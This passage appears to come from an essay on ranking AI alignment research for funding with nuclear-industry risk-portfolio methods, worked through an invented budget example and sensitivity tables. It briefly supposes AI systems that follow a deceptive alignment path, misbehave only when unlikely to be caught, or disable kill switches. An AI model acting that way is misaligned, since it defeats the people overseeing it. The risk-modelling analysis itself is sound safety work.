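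The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A prioritization of research activities* describes an earlier exercise that rated the regulator's projects on safety assurance, usefulness, appropriateness and resources. Ratings like these need weights before anyone can combine them. The 2003 guide describes how Weil and Apostolakis weighted ratings to choose which of many hundreds of operating experiences from across the nuclear industry a particular station should study in detail. They asked the people involved how much each objective mattered, multiplied each item's ratings by the resulting weights and added the results. Their experience suggests that people will probably want to change the first set of weights once they see the ranking it produces.

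### Choosing a set of safety measures

Engineers have gone further with equipment than with research. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, offer an alternative to importance measures that searches directly for the set of safety measures with the lowest remaining risk at each level of cost. It has four steps:

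1. Turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, in which events can depend on one another and a part can have more than two states, such as no leak, a minor leak or a major leak.
2. Estimate the probabilities from records or expert judgement.
3. List the possible actions, with the cost of each and its effect on the probabilities.
4. Have a program find the best affordable set, leaving out combinations that are not feasible.

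*Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017), a set of slides, applies the method to the airlock of a Canadian-designed CANDU reactor, where the top event is a failure to maintain the pressure boundary. For one valve, a calibration test costs 30 and divides the failure probability by 10, while a sensor costs 40 and divides it by 100. Both together cost 60 and divide it by 10,000. Assessing the two actions separately would give a joint cost of 70 and a reduction by a factor of only 1,000.

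By contrast, an analyst who uses risk reduction worth (RRW) fixes the part with the highest RRW, recalculates and repeats. In the airlock, the valve comes first, but RRW does not show which of its two actions to choose. The tank comes next, but the only action available for it is very expensive, so several cheap actions elsewhere might reduce risk more. Mancuso and colleagues found that, at different levels of cost, their method left considerably less risk than importance measures did. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (2019) extended the method to accidents that unfold over time.

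Ranking by an importance measure can still produce a good portfolio. Losoi (2013), in *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, looked for the best components to duplicate in a reactor's heat-removal system with 31 components and 147 minimal cut sets, where every duplication cost the same. As the budget grew, the best order in which to duplicate components was roughly their FV order. Duplicating one component reduced the system's failure probability to 47% of its original value, duplicating six reduced it to 9%, and duplicating all 31 reduced it only to 7%.

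FV probably worked well there because it was close to the right measure for the actions available. Duplicating the top component removed about 89% of its contribution to the risk (calculated here from its FV and the remaining risk), and duplicating most of the other components probably removed a similar percentage of theirs. FV gives nearly the right order when actions cost the same, remove similar percentages of their components' contributions, and do not interact much. Alignment research is unlikely to meet either of the first two conditions.

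### A procedure for alignment research

To apply the same idea to research, a funder has to allow for uncertain results and for changes to the model itself:

1. For each research direction, list a few possible outcomes and their probabilities, including no effect and harm. Compare each outcome with what would have happened without the funding.
2. Redraw the risk model for each outcome. A success might lower a failure probability, add a safeguard or make a threat more likely as a side effect. A discovery might add a threat path.
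3. Work out which decision would then be best, such as deploying a system or holding it back, and recalculate the risk under that decision.
4. Average the results, weighted by the probability of each outcome.
5. Repeat this for every set of directions the funder can afford, and choose the best set.

If an outcome adds a path, the funder should also add it to the model of what happens without the research. A study that improves no safeguard can still score well because it may change the decision in step 3.

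The calculation is easy for a computer. Eight directions form 256 possible sets, including the empty one. With three outcomes per direction, that makes 65,536 cases (own calculation), far fewer than the 1.34 million accident simulations in the Japanese reactor study. The first step is harder, especially when one direction changes another's chances of success, because the experts then have to estimate the outcomes jointly.

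### An example with a budget of two

Suppose a funder has two units of money and three programmes to choose from. The costs, chances and improvements are all invented.

- **Scalable alignment** costs 2 and has a 30% chance of lowering its safeguard's failure probability from 0.45 to 0.25.
- **Interpretability** costs 1 and has a 50% chance of lowering its safeguard's failure probability from 0.50 to 0.20.
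- **Redundant kill switches** cost 1 and have a 60% chance of going from a failure probability of 0.60 to 0.20.

The funder can afford either the alignment programme or the other two together. FV ranks scalable alignment first (0.47), interpretability fourth (0.34) and the kill switches joint seventh (0.18). The table shows the possible outcomes of each choice, assuming the programmes succeed or fail independently and the developer deploys in every case (own calculations from the bowtie model).

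| Choice | Outcome | Chance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment | Fails | 70% | 12.4% |
| | Succeeds | 30% | 9.9% |
| | **Average** | | **11.7%** |
| Interpretability and kill switches | Both fail | 20% | 12.4% |
| | Only interpretability succeeds | 20% | 9.9% |
| | Only kill switches succeed | 30% | 11.0% |
| | Both succeed | 30% | 8.5% |
| | **Average** | | **10.3%** |

The pair removes 2.1 percentage points of risk on average, and the alignment programme removes 0.8. The pair also has a 20% chance of achieving nothing, compared with 70% for the alignment programme.

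Much of FV's mistake here comes from ignoring cost. A funder who divided each FV by cost would fund interpretability first, have too little left for scalable alignment, and fund the kill switches instead. That is the right choice, but FV makes its advantage over scalable alignment look much smaller than it is. Interpretability and the kill switches share no path, so their FVs can be added, and the total is 0.51, compared with 0.47 for scalable alignment.

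A larger budget doesn't necessarily change the choice. With three units, a funder following FV would buy alignment and interpretability, which together remove 1.9 points. The cheaper pair still removes more, so the funder would do better to buy that pair and keep the third unit. With four units, the funder could buy all three programmes, which together remove 2.7 points (own calculations).

Choosing programmes by their individual scores can produce the wrong set even when each score is correct. Suppose a corrigibility programme also costs 1 and has a 60% chance of lowering its safeguard's failure probability from 0.60 to 0.20. By itself it removes 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for the kill switches and 1.3 for interpretability, so interpretability and corrigibility rank as the best two programmes costing 1. But both protect the deceptive alignment path, so together they remove only 2.0 points,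 slightly less than interpretability and the kill switches (own calculation).

The decision in step 3 can matter more than these differences. Suppose a government considers the benefits of deployment worth exactly an 11% risk and will allow it only below that level, so it refuses at the present 12.4%. The kill-switch programme alone is worth almost nothing, because its success would lower the risk only to 10.99%. Interpretability alone is worth 0.5 points, but the two together are worth 1.0, because the kill switches make deployment safer whenever interpretability also succeeds. The alignment programme is worth 0.3 (own calculations).

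### How far would the inputs have to move?

The next table takes the original example, in which deployment goes ahead, and changes one assumption at a time until the alignment programme ties with the pair (own calculations).

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment succeeds | 30% | 83% |
| Failure probability of alignment after success | 0.25 | Impossible, even at zero |
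| Chance that interpretability succeeds | 50% | Impossible, even at zero |
| Chance that kill switches succeed | 60% | Impossible, even at zero |
| Chances that interpretability and kill switches succeed, changed together | 50% and 60% | 18% and 22% |
| Share of the pair's benefit that carries over to later models, if all of alignment's does | 100% | 36% |

If either programme in the pair fails completely, the other still removes more risk than the alignment programme does, at half the cost. The last row is probably the biggest concern. The bowtie modellers give reasons to think a highly capable AI could disable several kill switches, whereas a good alignment technique might be designed for such a system.

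Smaller errors can also reverse the choice if they all favour the same side. The alignment programme catches up if its chance of success and its improvement are both 29% higher and those of the other programmes are both 22% lower. Experts who work on interpretability could easily be that optimistic about it.

The choice is more robust if the errors have no common direction. Suppose each programme's chance of success and its improvement can independently be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times the stated value. The pair is better in 665 of the 729 combinations, or 91% (own calculation).

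If an AI system always took the path most likely to succeed, the pair would lower the system's chance of success by 2.0 percentage points on average, while the alignment programme would not lower it at all (own calculation). The funder would therefore make the same choice whether it expected erratic or strategic systems.

### How funders set priorities now

Funders of alignment research appear to rely mainly on expert judgement, published research agendas and a rule of thumb called importance, tractability and neglectedness.

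Expert surveys are the simplest of these. A funder can ask specialists to rate a long list of topics and then average their answers. But the ratings don't show whether one topic rated 4 out of 5 for importance is worth more than two topics rated 3. If respondents rate each topic separately, several topics that would all fix the same problem can also all get high ratings.

Published agendas describe the work in more detail but usually leave readers to choose what to work on. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes problems in three areas, explains why they matter and suggests where researchers could start. It does not rank the problems or estimate how much solving them would reduce risk. One area is estimating the probability of failures too rare to find by random testing. Such failures matter because a system trying to escape supervision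 may misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. If this research succeeds, it could make the probabilities in a risk model more accurate, but no importance measure would give it a score.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems by what is holding up progress: experts have not reached a consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations have not carried out what experts already agree on. This helps a funder choose the right kind of project, because a new experiment may do little for a problem of the last kind. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list of problems does not mean an area is less important, since people may understand it too poorly to say what the problems are. Counting the items in an agenda would therefore be a poor way to divide a budget.

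Agendas can still identify research that would supply better inputs. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It recommends trying to quantify how likely the most promising control strategies are to succeed, and cites MIT research on using less capable AI systems to oversee more capable ones as an example.

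The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework comes closest to a calculation. In its quantitative form, the benefit of an extra dollar is the product of three factors:

- **Importance:** the benefit of solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

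In the bowtie model, a safeguard's importance is the risk that a perfect version would remove, so ranking by importance gives the same order as ranking by FV. The other two factors cover what FV leaves out. The table combines these two factors into the share of each problem that a programme solves on average (own calculations).

| Programme | Risk removed by a perfect safeguard | Average share solved | Cost | Risk removed per unit of cost |
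|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment | 5.8 points | 13% | 2 | 0.4 points |
| Interpretability | 4.2 points | 30% | 1 | 1.3 points |
| Redundant kill switches | 2.2 points | 40% | 1 | 0.9 points |

Used this way, the framework would put the three programmes in the right order. In practice, people often score the factors on rough scales and treat neglectedness as a sign that easy work remains. That may be reasonable when nobody can estimate the middle column, but a field can also have little funding because nobody knows how to make progress in it. The framework also estimates the value of each programme separately, so it would not account for the overlap between interpretability and corrigibility training.

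### Does the fuller method only add guesses?

Calculating FV in the bowtie model takes 17 numbers: six base probabilities and 11 failure probabilities. Suppose a funder applies the procedure to eight research directions, each with three possible outcomes and each affecting two safeguards. Each direction then needs two independent probabilities, six new values for the safeguards and a cost. That makes 72 more numbers (own calculation), hardly any of which would have good evidence behind them, not counting estimates of side effects or of how the directions influence one another.

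Multiplying guesses compounds their errors. If a safeguard's Birnbaum importance, the programme's chance of success and the size of the improvement could each easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is larger than the factor of 2.75 by which the pair in the example outranks the alignment programme (own calculation).

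*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It lists conditions that could allow dangerous AI behaviour to succeed, including weak safeguards, but does not weight them or turn them into a probability of catastrophe. Doing so would require precise definitions and evidence for the additional choices, such as the weights. A funder could likewise use the procedure's steps as discussion questions without calculating a total.

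One reply is that simpler rankings rely on the same guesses without stating them. A funder who follows FV is acting as if every programme cost the same and solved the same share of its problem. In the example, the shares range from 13% to 40%. Even rough expert estimates would improve on assuming equal shares, provided their errors were smaller than the real differences between programmes. If the experts' past predictions were no better than chance, the funder should assume equal shares. If their record were mediocre, the funder could move every estimate halfway towards the average, which would leave the pair ahead, 1.9 points to 1.2 (own calculation).

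Errors that affect every programme equally matter less than the factor of 3.3 suggests. If the experts are twice as optimistic as they should be about all three programmes, the expected benefits are all too high but the ranking does not change.

A funder can also work with ranges instead of single values. Toppila and Salo (2017), in *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, developed a method for this because the best portfolio can depend heavily on uncertain failure probabilities. De la Barra, Salo and Pourakbari Kasmaei (2026), in *Choosing Portfolios of Reinforcement Actions for Distribution Grids Based on Partial Information*, applied a similar approach to electricity grids. They keep every portfolio that no other beats across the possible values, rather than a single best one, and then examine what those portfolios have in common.

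Losoi's study shows why that can be useful. The budget covered duplicating 10 of the 31 components in the heat-removal system, and Losoi drew the components' failure probabilities 4,000 times at random from ranges. He found 97 different best portfolios, and the most common was best in only 18% of the draws. But four components were in nearly all of these portfolios and 13 were in almost none, so the analysis still settled what to do about 17 of the 31 components.

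Ranges do not help with paths that nobody has thought of, or with a bias that all the experts share. They also have to reflect the actual uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide acknowledges that methods for estimating uncertainty are much less developed than methods for using the estimates. The objection is therefore strongest when two portfolios are close. If one is clearly worse under almost any plausible assumptions, a funder can reject it without trusting the exact figures.

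Youngblood and his colleagues do not recommend a full analysis for every decision either. A funder could start with costs and FV, then add chances of success, and estimate interactions only for programmes that protect the same paths. It could stop once further estimates were unlikely to change the choice. Ten experts would spend under 30 hours in total on eight directions and their main safeguards, and their time would cost little compared with a $10 million programme.

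The funder should also test the method on cases where it already knows the answer, as Weil and Apostolakis recommend for their rankings. It could ask experts who have not seen the results to estimate the effects of completed projects, then check whether the method would have chosen the ones that worked. If not, using it on future research would be hard to justify.
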